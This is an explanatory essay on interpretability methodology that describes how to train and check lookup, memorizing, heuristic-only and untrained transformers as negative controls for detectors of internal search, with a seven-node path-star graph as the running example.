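# Memorizing and Heuristic-Only Networks as Negative Controls for Search Detection

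## Why a search detector must be tried on networks that do not search

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. One open question is whether a given network searches. A network that picks the right turn in a maze may have explored and compared the possible continuations, or it may have relied on a stored association or a rule of thumb. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this question for a strong chess network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, and others have investigated it for networks that find routes through graphs. Their methods are indirect because they detect signs of search, some of which can also appear in networks that do not search. A network known not to search can therefore serve as a negative control, meaning that any search a method detects in it is a false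 alarm.

### A graph with seven nodes

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. In a directed graph every edge runs one way. Take the seven nodes A to G and the six edges A to B, A to C, B to D, C to E, D to F and E to G:

A → B → D → F
A → C → E → G

The task is to output the next node on the path from A to a goal, which is either F or G. The right answer is B if the goal is F and C if it is G. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) gave small networks the same task on larger graphs. The graph here is a small case of what Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, called a path-star graph, in which several arms leave one central node and the goal is at the tip of one of them. Only the first step is hard, because each later node can be found by looking up a single edge, as *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision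 Adulteration* (2025) points out.

There are at least three ways to choose that first step.

One way to find the answer is to explore the edges. A leads to B and C, B leads to D, C leads to E, and D leads to F. The goal lies on the branch that began with B, so the answer is B. This takes a lookahead of three, meaning that the search must examine three steps beyond the start to settle the answer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* formally defines lookahead as the length of the correct path or of the longest competing path, whichever is smaller, because a search can settle the answer either by finding the goal or by ruling out every wrong branch. Here both lengths are three.

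If the graph never changes, a stored table also works. A traveller can reach six nodes from A, two each from B and C, and one each from D and E, which makes 12 reachable pairs of start and goal. The table needs 12 rows, each giving the first step for one pair. A network that works this way is a lookup network.

The remaining option is a local rule, such as "step to a neighbour that is not a dead end". A network that relies on such a rule is a heuristic-only network. On this graph the rule does no better than a coin toss, because B and C each have one edge in and one edge out, so they look the same from A. Without the edge from C to E, C is a dead end, and the same rule is right every time the goal is F.

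From here on, search means computing a route from the given graph by extending and comparing candidate nodes or paths, one after another or in parallel. The table does not meet this definition because it never uses the graph, and the local rule does not meet it because it never extends a candidate past the first neighbour.

The words "in parallel" matter because textbooks describe search as sequential. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, describe it as choosing among alternatives, remembering what has already been explored and backtracking when a branch fails. The trained networks in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* instead kept, for each node, a set of the nodes reachable from it, and merged these sets at each layer. On the seven-node graph, B's set would begin with D, and D's with F. One merge would give B both D and F, and the network would then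 only have to find the neighbour of A whose set contains the goal. The network never backtracks, but it does extend and compare candidates, so this counts as search.

Working backwards from the goal only barely meets the definition of search. The path grows step by step from the graph at hand, but there is very little to compare. F has one incoming edge, from D, which has one from B, which has one from A. Bachmann and Nagarajan noted that the puzzle is easy in this direction because there is no fork.

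A network that writes out its search in words needs no detector, because anyone can read the search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), for example, researchers trained a model to print a search tree as it evaluated positions, expanded them and passed the results back to the root. Detection is hard when any search happens inside the network before it outputs a word.

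### Why right answers are not enough

On the fixed seven-node graph, the table and the exploring procedure agree on all 12 pairs, so no test of answers on that graph can separate them. They differ in how they compute those answers. The essay *Searching for Search* also locates internal optimization in the structure of what a system computes, and not just in its behaviour.

Even the local rule can look competent. Suppose it steps to the goal whenever the goal is next door, and otherwise to any neighbour that is not a dead end. Six of the 12 pairs start from B, C, D or E, where there is only one way to go. Two more ask for the way from A to B or C, which are next door. The last four are coin tosses. The expected score is 10 out of 12, or 83%, for a rule that never looks further than one edge. (This is arithmetic on the example, not a measured result.)

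Experiments also show that a network can score well without searching. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 path-star problems until they fitted every one, then tested them on new problems of the same shape. Accuracy fell to about one in *d*, where *d* is the number of arms, which matches picking an arm at random. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, used graphs with two arms of five nodes each. Networks trained to predict one node at a time stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of training data, while those trained to predict two at a time reached 100% with half a million examples. In a simplified version of the task, the successful network first attended to the goal and then followed an edge backwards. The same architecture trained on the same graphs can therefore end up with or without a working procedure, and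 a detector should distinguish the two cases.

How strongly a correct answer suggests search depends on where the graph is stored. An in-context graph has its edges listed in the prompt and changes from prompt to prompt. An in-weights graph is one fixed graph that the network learns during training and never sees in the prompt. A complete table of answers is small for an in-weights graph but impractically large for an in-context one. If the seven nodes can take any of 100 labels, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, and the six edges can come in any order, the graph above yields about 58 quadrillion different prompts. A network can memorize its training prompts, but that won't help it answer a new one.

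The division is less clean than it sounds. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the edges of one large path-star graph and on the full paths to some of its tips. The networks then found paths to other tips, whose full paths they had never seen. The paper's explanation is that the network places the nodes in a kind of map, where closeness reflects the number of steps between them, rather than storing edges as separate facts. It can then choose a first step by picking the node that lies in the direction of the target. This probably isn't search under the working definition, since the network extends no path when it answers, but it isn't a plain lookup table either.

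Putting a graph's edges in the prompt does not guarantee that a network uses them. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) reports that networks trained on subgraphs of one 10-node graph, with 40% or 60% of the edges missing, first memorized the full graph and adapted to the subgraphs only gradually.

### What the detectors measure

The networks are transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which in the graph task are mostly node names, and turns each token into a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes a weighted mixture of information from other tokens for each token, and the layer adds the result to that token's list. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the prompt, whereas the weights, which are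 set in training, stay fixed. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a score for each possible next token. Depth matters for search because each layer can combine the results of earlier layers. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a transformer with *k* layers, for *k* of three or more, can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead, which means two steps with three layers, three with four, and five with five. A network's shallowness alone therefore doesn't rule out search on a small graph.

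A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To build one for the running example, a researcher would run the network on many prompts, record the activations at token A in some layer, and train the classifier to predict whether D lies on the correct path. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain that information before the network takes its first step. This suggests lookahead, but it does not show that the network uses the information or that it got the information by searching.

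Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. Researchers run the network with goal G and save its activations. They then run it with goal F, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the first run. If the answer moves from B towards C, that activation carried something the answer depended on. What the test can show depends on the choice of inputs. Jenner and colleagues wanted pairs that differ in a small detail that should affect look-ahead but have little effect on shallow heuristics. On the graph, making D lead to G and E lead to F would be such a change, because it reverses the correct first step and leaves everything around A unchanged. The edge-swap test for checking controls is based on this idea.

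Attribution assigns each input or component a score for its contribution to an output. A common score is how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. If the edge from D to F scores highly when the network answers B, that does not by itself show that the network looked that far ahead.

A circuit is the subset of a network's components said to carry out a given computation. Researchers often look for one by switching components off and keeping those whose loss damages the answer. They usually check whether the subset still gives the original outputs when everything else is off. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* went further and reconstructed, for each prompt, a graph of what information each token passed to which other tokens, using patching to establish what each transfer depended on. It then checked that graph for merging of reachable sets.

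In all of these cases, the conclusion that the network searches is inferred from the measurement, and similar inferences have been badly wrong elsewhere.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*). They then ran a standard analysis, comparing the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in each of 8,064 small cubes of tissue, called voxels. The difference was statistically significant in sixteen voxels, several of them clustered inside the brain cavity.

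The researchers counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce so strong a signal less than once in a thousand tries. Among 8,064 voxels, about eight should pass on noise alone, and neighbouring voxels tend to pass together, so the noise can look like an active region. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. In the journal article of the same name, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging studies from 2008 had made such a correction. In *NeuroImage*, 193 out of 260 had.

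The dead fish was a good choice because nobody could dispute that the cluster was a false positive. A reader might have taken the same cluster in a living volunteer for a discovery.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. It defines a "dead salmon" as a full analysis that returns an explanation even though the system is known to lack the relevant mechanism. The paper collects cases from attribution, probing, circuit discovery and other causal methods, all of which have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Correcting for multiple testing removes only the easy cases. In the harder ones, the effect is large compared with chance and shrinks or disappears only when the comparison is with another network.

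The salmon's active voxels were false positives. For a search detector, a false positive is a report of search in a network that does not search. The false-positive rate is the share of non-searching networks on which the detector makes this error, and specificity is the share on which it correctly reports no search. Sensitivity is the share of searching networks in which it reports search, so measuring it requires positive controls, which are networks known to search. A detector needs both specificity and sensitivity, since one that never reports search has perfect specificity but is useless.

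*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows the opposite failure in a standard test for simplified models of physical systems, which checks whether a model predicts its own future. An empty model that turns every state into zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. In a separate set of constructed systems, the test alone accepted 47 of 72 worthless candidates. When the model also had to preserve chosen measurements of the original system, none of the worthless candidates passed, while all 24 genuine models still did.

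A negative control is a stricter test the more closely it resembles a network that searches. According to *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a control should match everything that could produce the finding except the thing claimed, and it should go through the whole analysis, including any step that selects which results to keep. The circuit method in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found its algorithm in trained networks and not in an untrained one, and the paper calls the method "highly specific" on that basis. But an untrained network cannot do the task, and it differs from the trained ones in nearly everything, including search. A lookup network that gives the right answers is a stricter control, because a detector that merely responds to competence would find nothing in the untrained network but would wrongly report search in the lookup network.

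### Why small graphs

A network can serve as a negative control only if we know that it does not search, and small graphs make it possible to know this. A few lines of ordinary code can compute the right answer to every question. The complete table for the running example has 12 rows, so we can specify exactly what a lookup network would need to store. An experimenter can also list the likely shortcuts: avoid dead ends, step to the goal if it is adjacent, take whichever edge comes first in the prompt, or prefer a certain label. The experimenter can then calculate the score each shortcut would earn and build graphs on which the shortcuts give different answers from search.

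This is not possible in chess, where Jenner and colleagues had no list of the heuristics a network might use, so they used a smaller, weaker network as a stand-in. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that the strong network could solve and the weak one could not. This makes heuristics a less likely explanation for the strong network's success on these puzzles, but it cannot rule out heuristics that only the strong network has.

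## Training networks that look up paths or follow local rules

An ideal control would have the same architecture as the searching network, take the same prompts, and give the same correct answers without searching. No training method can produce such a control for in-context graphs. If the labels are random and no local cue reveals the answer, a network that finds the right first step on new graphs must be computing it from the edges. Every control therefore lacks at least one of an edge list in the prompt, new graphs, correct answers, or training. Which one it lacks matters, because that difference may be the only reason a detector gives a negative result on the control.

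### One fixed graph, learned by heart

The most direct way to get a lookup network is to leave the graph out of the prompt. A researcher keeps the seven-node graph fixed, gives the network only a start and a goal, and trains it on all 12 reachable pairs until it gets every one right. Because the prompt contains no graph to explore, the network's answers must come from what it stored in training.

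Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, worked out what such a network stores. They trained transformers on paths through one fixed directed graph. Each training example gave the start, the goal and a valid path between them, and the network learned to predict each next node. Their analysis rests on two tables:

- The adjacency table has a 1 for current node *i* and next node *k* if *k* directly follows *i* on some training path.
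- The reachability table has a 1 for goal *t* and node *k* if *k* appears after the start on some training path that ends at *t*.

The rule is to step to a node that has a 1 in both tables, meaning it is adjacent to the current node and recorded as leading to the goal.

One layer with one attention head is enough to carry out this rule. In the simplified transformer that Wang and colleagues analysed, the score of each candidate *k* is the sum of two stored numbers:

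score(*k*) = *M*(current node, *k*) + *V*(goal, *k*)

The network turns these scores into probabilities. *M* serves as the adjacency table and *V* as the reachability table. The network learns both through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors. Gradient descent keeps lowering *M*(*i*, *k*) if *k* never follows *i* in the training paths, but if *k* sometimes does, it raises *M*(*i*, *k*) again once the value gets too low. The same happens in *V*, so observed pairs end up with larger entries than the rest. Ordinary one-layer networks, without the simplifications, gave similar results. On a graph of 100 nodes, nearly all their attention went to the goal token, and the large entries in their version of *M* matched the real edges.

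Under the working definition this is lookup. The network checks A's neighbours against a stored list, but it never extends any of them.

The tables can also lack the information needed to choose the next node. Suppose the training paths are the six single edges plus A → B → D and B → D → F, and the network must find a path from A to F. *V* has a high entry for goal F and node D, because D lies on a path to F. It has none for F and B, because B appears on that path only as the start. B and C therefore score as neighbours of A but not as leading to F, while D scores as leading to F but is not a neighbour of A. The network has to guess, and it might even jump straight to D. Joining the two longer training paths would settle the question, but next-node training doesn't reward the network for joining them.

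Wang and colleagues found this gap in practice. Accuracy was much lower on most pairs that could only be connected by joining several training paths, and networks with six layers and six heads had the same problem. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) reported accuracy of over 90% for routes that the two tables cover and about 60% for routes just beyond them. They also showed that training a network to predict several nodes ahead fills in some of the missing reachability but may also add edges that do not exist.

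A network with those gaps filled in still only reads stored numbers when it answers, so it is still a lookup network. It is a less convenient control, though. Failure on exactly the unobserved routes is good evidence that a network is using a table, and plain next-node training makes that failure easy to predict. (On large fixed graphs, a network may instead form the kind of internal map that Noroozizadeh and colleagues described.)

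This control matches the searching network in architecture and accuracy, but its prompts contain no edge list. A detector that tracks how information moves between edge tokens has nothing to track, so a negative result is weak evidence that it responds only to search. One fix is to add a random decoy edge list to every prompt, unrelated to the graph that determines the answers. The prompts then look like the searching network's, but the control gains nothing by using the edges in them.

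### Memorizing a small set of prompts

A researcher who wants real edge lists in the prompts can keep the number of prompts small enough to memorize. There are 7! = 5,040 ways to assign the labels 1 to 7 to the seven nodes. Swapping the two arms gives the same graph, so there are 2,520 different graphs, each with two possible goals. If the prompt always lists the edges in a standard order, such as sorted by label, this gives 5,040 possible prompts, and a table with one row for each covers them all.

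A transformer can store such a table. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks fitted 200,000 path-star problems exactly, about 40 times as many as the table contains. If the six edges can come in any order, the number of prompts grows 720-fold to about 3.6 million, or 18 times what those networks fitted. With 100 labels as well, the number reaches the 58 quadrillion calculated earlier.

A network with room for a table will not necessarily build one. If it trains on all 5,040 prompts, none are left to test whether it memorized them or found a general method, so it is safer to train on a small part, say 500. A pure memorizer that guesses between the two neighbours on the other 4,540 would get about 2,770 right overall, or 55%. (These figures are illustrative.) The prompts for both goals of a graph should go on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise the network could answer a held-out prompt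 by picking the neighbour that was wrong for the other goal.

Some transformers memorize in this way. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained eight-layer transformers with 1.6 million parameters on star graphs to predict only the first step of the path. The networks typically began by learning to output any neighbour of the start, which is right as often as a random pick among the neighbours. They then either learned the multi-step method and reached perfect accuracy on new graphs, or memorized the training graphs and stayed at chance on new ones.

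The outcome depended mainly on arm length. With three nodes per arm, the networks solved the task for most numbers of arms, including the two arms of the running example. With four or more nodes per arm they failed, and extra layers, width or attention heads did not help. The success on shorter arms qualifies Bachmann and Nagarajan's report of complete failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan measured first-step accuracy on arms with four nodes beyond the start, where Xu and colleagues also saw failure, so the two papers agree at that length.

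The seven-node graph is therefore risky for building controls unless the training set is small, because a network given plenty of fresh prompts may well learn a real multi-step method. A graph with two arms of four nodes, nine nodes in all, is safer because Xu and colleagues' networks failed on it anyway. A checkpoint saved between the two stages could serve as a heuristic-only network from the same training run.

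With only two arms, as in the seven-node graph, a detector that looks for attention along the correct path could also miss a network that searches. Xu and colleagues measured the share of edge attention that went to the correct path. With three or more arms, networks that solved the task concentrated their attention on that path, while networks that failed spread it evenly. With two arms, about half went to the correct path whether or not the network solved the task. Xu and colleagues suggest that the successful network may have followed one arm forwards and chosen the other if the first missed the goal. Three arms would therefore make a fairer test.

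The memorizing network has the same architecture and prompt format as the searching network, but it matches that network's accuracy only on prompts it has memorized, so the detector has to run on those prompts. On new prompts, the memorizing network just picks a neighbour, so the test would be of a heuristic-only network instead.

### Random answers

Even with a small training set, a network trained on correct answers might learn part of the general method. Training on random answers removes any benefit from doing so. The researcher keeps the 500 prompts, labels each with one of the start's two neighbours, chosen by a single coin toss, and trains the network on these labels. Exploring the rest of the graph cannot help predict them, so the network has to memorize them to reach 100% accuracy.

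About half of the network's answers will be wrong as directions to the goal. The roughly 250 prompts it answers correctly are the most useful, because on these it gives the same output as a searching network would, but for reasons unrelated to the path. If the detector runs only on these prompts, differences in correctness cannot explain its results.

Randomizing instead by shuffling the true answers among all 500 prompts would make the network a poorer match. With seven labels, the new answer would be a neighbour of the start only about two times in seven, so the network would have to unlearn even the rule of stepping to a neighbour.

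If the answer is instead chosen by a fresh coin toss every time a prompt appears, the network cannot memorize it. The best it can do is give each neighbour a probability of one half, which makes it a heuristic-only network. This method works with any number of prompts, including the 58 quadrillion.

### Graphs on which a local rule pays

Local rules can also arise with true answers, if the training graphs reward them. Suppose the goal is a neighbour of the start in 80% of prompts, and in the other 20% the network guesses between two neighbours. It gets the 80% right by stepping to the goal and half of the rest by luck. That makes 90% accuracy without search. More generally, if the goal is adjacent in a share *p* of prompts and the start has *k* neighbours, the score is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. With five neighbours it would be 84%. (The shares are invented for the example.)

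Because 10% of the answers are still wrong, training can push the network to learn more than the rule. A researcher can remove that pressure by assigning coin-toss answers to the 20% of prompts where the rule fails. Another option is to train only on graphs where a rule never fails. The running example without the edge from C to E is such a graph if the goal is always F, since avoiding dead ends then scores 100%. When the researcher puts the edge back after training, the rule's score drops to 50%. This network has the same architecture and prompt format as the searching one and matches its accuracy on its own graphs, but those graphs are less varied.

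*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* shows how much the choice of training graphs matters. The researchers trained the same architecture on three different sets of graphs. Each network had six layers, one attention head per layer and a width of 16 (the length of the list of numbers the network keeps for each token), and trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes.

The "naive" graphs were random, as were their start and goal nodes. Each node had one parent with probability 5/8, or two, three or four parents with probability 1/8 each. Most of these problems needed a lookahead of only one or two, and almost none needed more than six. The "star" graphs had a random number of arms of random length. The "balanced" graphs had lookaheads spread evenly up to 20, and the researchers designed them so that local rules would not work.

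The naive network had low accuracy on graphs that needed more lookahead, even at a lookahead of five, which appeared in its training data. The star network did reasonably well on balanced graphs and less well on naive ones. The balanced network was nearly perfect on all three kinds. Another network, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12, also succeeded at 13 and 14, but not beyond.

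Using the naive network as a negative control would be a mistake, because it may still do some search. A lookahead of two already takes a network past the first neighbour, so the naive network may well search a short distance and then fail. Its low accuracy on long routes shows only that it doesn't search far.

The construction of the balanced graphs is more useful because it shows which cues a network could exploit. The procedure begins with a chain from start to goal and adds branches that are at least as long, so that a short branch can't reveal the answer. The start is then the only node with no incoming edge, and every other node has exactly one. The procedure therefore adds a chain leading into the start, then extra randomly connected nodes, some of which end up with many edges. Finally, it shuffles the labels. Deliberately leaving out one of these safeguards gives a training set in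 which one known local cue may help the network.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, describe a training method supported by theory. They trained two-layer transformers to mark every pair of nodes connected by a path, using random 20-node graphs in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. The networks marked every pair correctly on almost all new graphs of this kind, but on almost no graphs made of two separate ten-node chains.

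Ye and colleagues analyze a simplified transformer and trace the failure to a rule based on degree, the number of edges at a node. In a random graph, two nodes with many edges are probably connected, so the rule often works. A network with *L* layers can follow connections for up to 3^*L* steps. If many training graphs contain connected nodes farther apart than that, the step-by-step method cannot account for those connections, and training strengthens the degree rule instead. When the researchers removed every training graph with a distance above nine, the limit for two layers, the same architecture learned to handle the two chains.

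Training with and without the long graphs thus produces two networks with the same architecture and prompt format, one a candidate negative control and the other a candidate positive control. The negative control may still contain part of the step-by-step method. The weights of the simplified networks that Ye and colleagues analyzed combined that method with the degree rule, and failure on the chains does not prove that the method is absent. The recipe also needs adjusting for small graphs. Two nodes in a seven-node graph can be at most six steps apart, so only a one-layer network, which has a limit of three, could be given a route longer than its limit.

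The training objective can also encourage a network to learn a local rule. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to output the whole path, giving them the correct path so far at each step. The networks quickly learned to produce each node after the first by looking up a single edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer.

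Once the network has learned the cheat, only the first node still provides a training signal for planning, and that signal is weak. Suppose the correct method chains *l* simple operations, each with *c* candidates. One wrong operation makes the answer wrong, so the network gets no partial credit and has to find the one correct combination out of *c*^*l*. With ten candidates and three operations, that is one in 1,000.

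Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed the cheat by giving trained networks a random neighbour of the start as if it were the correct first step. Except on graphs with many arms, the networks nearly always followed that neighbour's arm to its tip, whether or not the goal was there. On the running example, such a network, when given the correct path so far, would predict five of the six nodes correctly and have a 50% chance of choosing correctly at the only fork.

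Changing the objective can remove the shortcut. When Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct path during training, some networks trained on the easier graphs learned the task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on every path-star graph tested, using an objective that also trains the network to predict its own next internal state. The shortcut therefore depends on the training objective, and a researcher can use the same graphs to train both a control and a network that learns the task by changing only that objective.

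Failed training runs are another possible source of controls. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* trained 14 networks for each graph size, identical except for their random starting weights. As the graphs grew, fewer networks learned the task. The failed networks are attractive candidates because they share their architecture, data and objective with the successful ones. They need checking, though, because a network that fails overall may have learned to search part of the way.

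### Networks too shallow to search

All the recipes so far depend on what a network happens to learn. In theory, limiting its depth is more reliable, because a network with too few layers could not search far enough however it was trained. The theory is sound, but it is of little use for a graph with seven nodes.

In the latest result, from November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi studied depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes and then backs up to try another. They measured a layer's size as the number of attention heads times the width times the number of bits in each stored number, which is roughly how much information the layer can bring to a single token. They proved that a one-layer network needs a size at least proportional to the number of edges to find the one edge that leaves a given node. On dense graphs with *N* nodes, that means a size proportional to *N*². Two layers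 can run an entire depth-first search, writing out one move at a time, with a size of about *N* log *N*.

This result rules out nothing in the running example. "At least proportional to" does not specify the constant, so the result describes how the required size grows but gives no minimum for a particular graph. A single head of width 16 with 32-bit numbers already has a size of 512, while the graph has only six edges. The theorem also does not cover this case, because it requires at least ten nodes when a graph has six edges.

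Other depth results guarantee success, but researchers can easily misread them as limits. Ma and Sojoudi's formula gives a lookahead of three with four layers, which shows that four layers are enough for their construction but not whether fewer would do. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that *d* layers can decide whether two nodes are connected in any graph with up to 2^((*d*−20)/2) nodes. Seven nodes would require 26 layers under this formula, but Xu and colleagues' networks solved the seven-node star with eight layers.

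Width can also make up for missing depth. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) shows that a two-layer transformer can distinguish one large cycle from two smaller ones if its width grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The network packs all the edges into one token, and the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately, computes the answer. The proof assumes that this step can compute any function. A complete edge table for seven nodes has only 49 yes-or-no entries, which fit in a single token in most transformers. A shallow network could then get the right answer from the packed graph, and its depth alone would not show whether it searched or used one very large lookup table.

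Ye and colleagues' limit of 3^*L* steps is exact, so it applies even to small graphs, at least for their simplified transformer with no negative weights. But it allows three steps with one layer, as many as the running example needs. One layer can reach that far because each token in their setup starts with the list of its node's neighbours, and one round of attention combines three such lists. With an edge list as input, the same reach may take more layers, so a depth limit holds only for a particular input format.

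A more reliable method is to restrict the information the network can use by blocking attention between chosen tokens. Suppose the token that produces the answer can attend only to the goal and to the edges that touch the start, and those tokens can attend to nothing else. If the edges come in random order, the answer cannot depend on the edge from D to F, whatever the network's weights or width. However, accuracy on the two-arm graph then cannot rise above 50%. Accuracy would return to 100% if the restricted network were trained on graphs where the dead-end rule always works and could also use the edges that leave the start's neighbours, though it would still have no information about anything more than two steps from the start.

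### Untrained networks

The cheapest control is a network with random weights. It costs nothing to train, so a researcher can make hundreds.

A network with random weights is also the weakest control, because it does not solve the task. With seven labels, it would be right about one time in seven, compared with one in two for a network that has only learned to pick a neighbour. If a detector finds search in random weights, it has a serious fault, but finding none is the easiest test for it to pass.

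| Control | Same as the searching network | Different | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup on one fixed graph | Architecture, accuracy | No edges in the prompt, or only decoys | Does the detector report search whenever a network gives correct routes? |
| Memorized prompts | Architecture, prompt format, accuracy on those prompts | Chance accuracy on new graphs | Does it report search when a network recalls answers despite having the edges in its prompt? |
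| Fixed coin-toss answers | Architecture, prompt format, fit to the training labels | About half the answers are wrong | Does it report search when finding the path could not have helped in training? |
| Graphs that reward a local rule | Architecture, prompt format, accuracy on those graphs | Narrower range of graphs | Does it mistake a local rule for lookahead? |
| Restricted view | Prompt format, number of layers and width | Blocked attention, usually lower accuracy | Does it report lookahead when distant edges cannot affect the answer? |
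| Too few layers | Prompt format | Depth, usually accuracy | Does it still report deep search when depth is scarce? (Informative only where an exact limit applies.) |
| Random weights | Architecture, prompt format | No training, does not solve the task | Does it report search in any network of this architecture? |

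## Checking that a control does not search

A training recipe makes a network unlikely to search, but gradient descent sometimes produces a method that nobody intended. Researchers therefore have to check each control, using evidence from something other than the detector under test.

Using the detector itself to check the controls would be circular. Suppose a researcher trains 40 controls and the detector reports search in two of them. The researcher decides that those two must have learned to search and drops them. The detector now has no false alarms in the remaining 38 networks, but any detector would get this score, because the procedure removes every network it flags. Checking the controls with a similar method, such as a second probe, is only slightly better, since the same features of a network can cause both methods to make the same mistake.

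That leaves the control's behaviour and its construction, meaning what information the network could use and what its training rewarded. If the prompt contains no edges, or if blocked attention keeps distant edges away from the answer, then the answer cannot depend on those edges. Training on fixed coin-toss answers gives a weaker guarantee, because it never rewards the network for using distant edges but doesn't prevent it from using them. The guarantee is weaker still for controls trained on true answers, so most of the evidence has to come from their behaviour.

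Behavioural evidence, meaning how a network's outputs change when the prompts change, is better for ruling controls out than for ruling them in. If a network solves new problems on which no shortcut works, it must be using the edges, so it is no longer a safe control. Failing those problems doesn't make a network a safe control, because it may still contain part of a search procedure that doesn't yet affect its answers. Whatever evidence researchers use, they should settle the list of controls before running the detector on any of them.

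### New labels and new graphs

The simplest test is to rename the nodes in prompts the network has already fitted. If B and E exchange names in the running example, the edges become A to E, A to C, E to D, C to B, D to F and B to G, and the correct first step towards F changes from B to E. A network that works from the edges should change its answer to E, while one that recalls its training prompts has no entry for the renamed prompt and has to guess.

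The new names must be labels that appeared in training. Training never adjusts the numbers that represent an unused label, so even a network that searches could fail on it and be mistaken for a lookup network. Shuffling familiar labels avoids this. The renaming test also can't distinguish a local rule from search, since a rule like "step to a neighbour that is not a dead end" works whatever the nodes are called. Nor does the test apply to a graph stored in the network's weights, because renaming the nodes turns the prompt into a question about a different graph.

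On the two-arm shape, testing on unseen graphs is the same check as testing on renamed nodes, because all 2,520 labelled versions are renamings of a single graph. To test on a graph with a new structure, the researcher has to change the shape by adding an arm, a side branch or an extra node.

The training and test sets also need to be properly separated. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* removed training examples that exactly matched a test example. That is enough when graphs are large and labels are random, but with seven nodes it would miss training examples that list a test graph's edges in a different order. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter split. It generated about 12 million graphs of three to ten nodes, no two of them identical under renaming of the nodes, and kept 20% for testing, so a network could not pass by recognizing a training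 graph with renamed nodes.

A control could still pass by using a rule of thumb that suits most graphs of the kind tested, as the degree rule did on random 20-node graphs. Low accuracy is ambiguous too. With two arms, guessing gives 50%, so a control that scores 55% on a hundred new prompts may be lucky or have a weak search component. New prompts are easy to generate, so the researcher should use thousands.

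### Accuracy at each lookahead

An overall score doesn't show which problems a network can solve. Most problems on simple random graphs need a lookahead of only one or two, so a network that can only step to an adjacent goal may still look competent on average.

Splitting accuracy by lookahead can reveal whether a control searches. A heuristic-only network should do well at a lookahead of one and fall to chance from two onwards. If the drop comes later, the network probably searches a limited distance. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 would therefore make a bad negative control, even though it failed at lookaheads beyond 14.

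Sorting problems by their distance to the goal is an easy way to get this test wrong. Without the edge from C to E, F is still three steps from A, but the only competing branch ends after one step. The lookahead is therefore one, and the dead-end rule always gets the right answer. A researcher who sorted by distance would see perfect accuracy at three steps and might reject a good control.

A network may also fail on problems with more lookahead because of prompt length. These problems tend to have more edges, and the network may have rarely seen such long prompts in training. Padding the shorter prompts with irrelevant edges until all prompts have the same length rules out this explanation.

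### The edge-swap test

In the running example, the way to G begins with C. Now replace the edges D to F and E to G with D to G and E to F:

A → B → D → G
A → C → E → F

The path to G now begins with B. The start and goal are the same, every node has as many edges in and out as before, and nothing has changed within two steps of A. A network whose first step depends only on A's surroundings should give the same answer as before.

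The researcher makes many such pairs and records both answers for each pair. Counting how often the answer changes is not enough, because a network that guesses will also change its answer about half the time. The table gives the expected results for networks that always step to one of A's two neighbours. (This is arithmetic, not measurement.)

| Network | Both answers right | Both wrong | Same answer twice |
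|---|---|---|---|
| Searches three steps ahead | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows a fixed local rule | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses separately on each prompt | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Has memorized both prompts | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows the test's main weakness. Swapping the two edges has the same effect as exchanging the names F and G, so the swapped prompt is another row in the complete table of 5,040, and a network that has memorized the whole table passes the edge-swap test perfectly. The swapped prompts must therefore be new to the network, but then the test can only show what a memorizer does when it has no stored answer. It cannot show how the network answered a memorized prompt, so the researcher has to infer that from how the network was trained.

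The order of the edges can also reveal the answer. Suppose every prompt lists one whole arm and then the other: A to B, B to D, D to F, A to C, C to E, E to G. A network could locate the goal in the list and pick whichever neighbour of A appears in the same half. This rule gets both prompts of every pair right without following any edges, but it stops working if the edges are shuffled.

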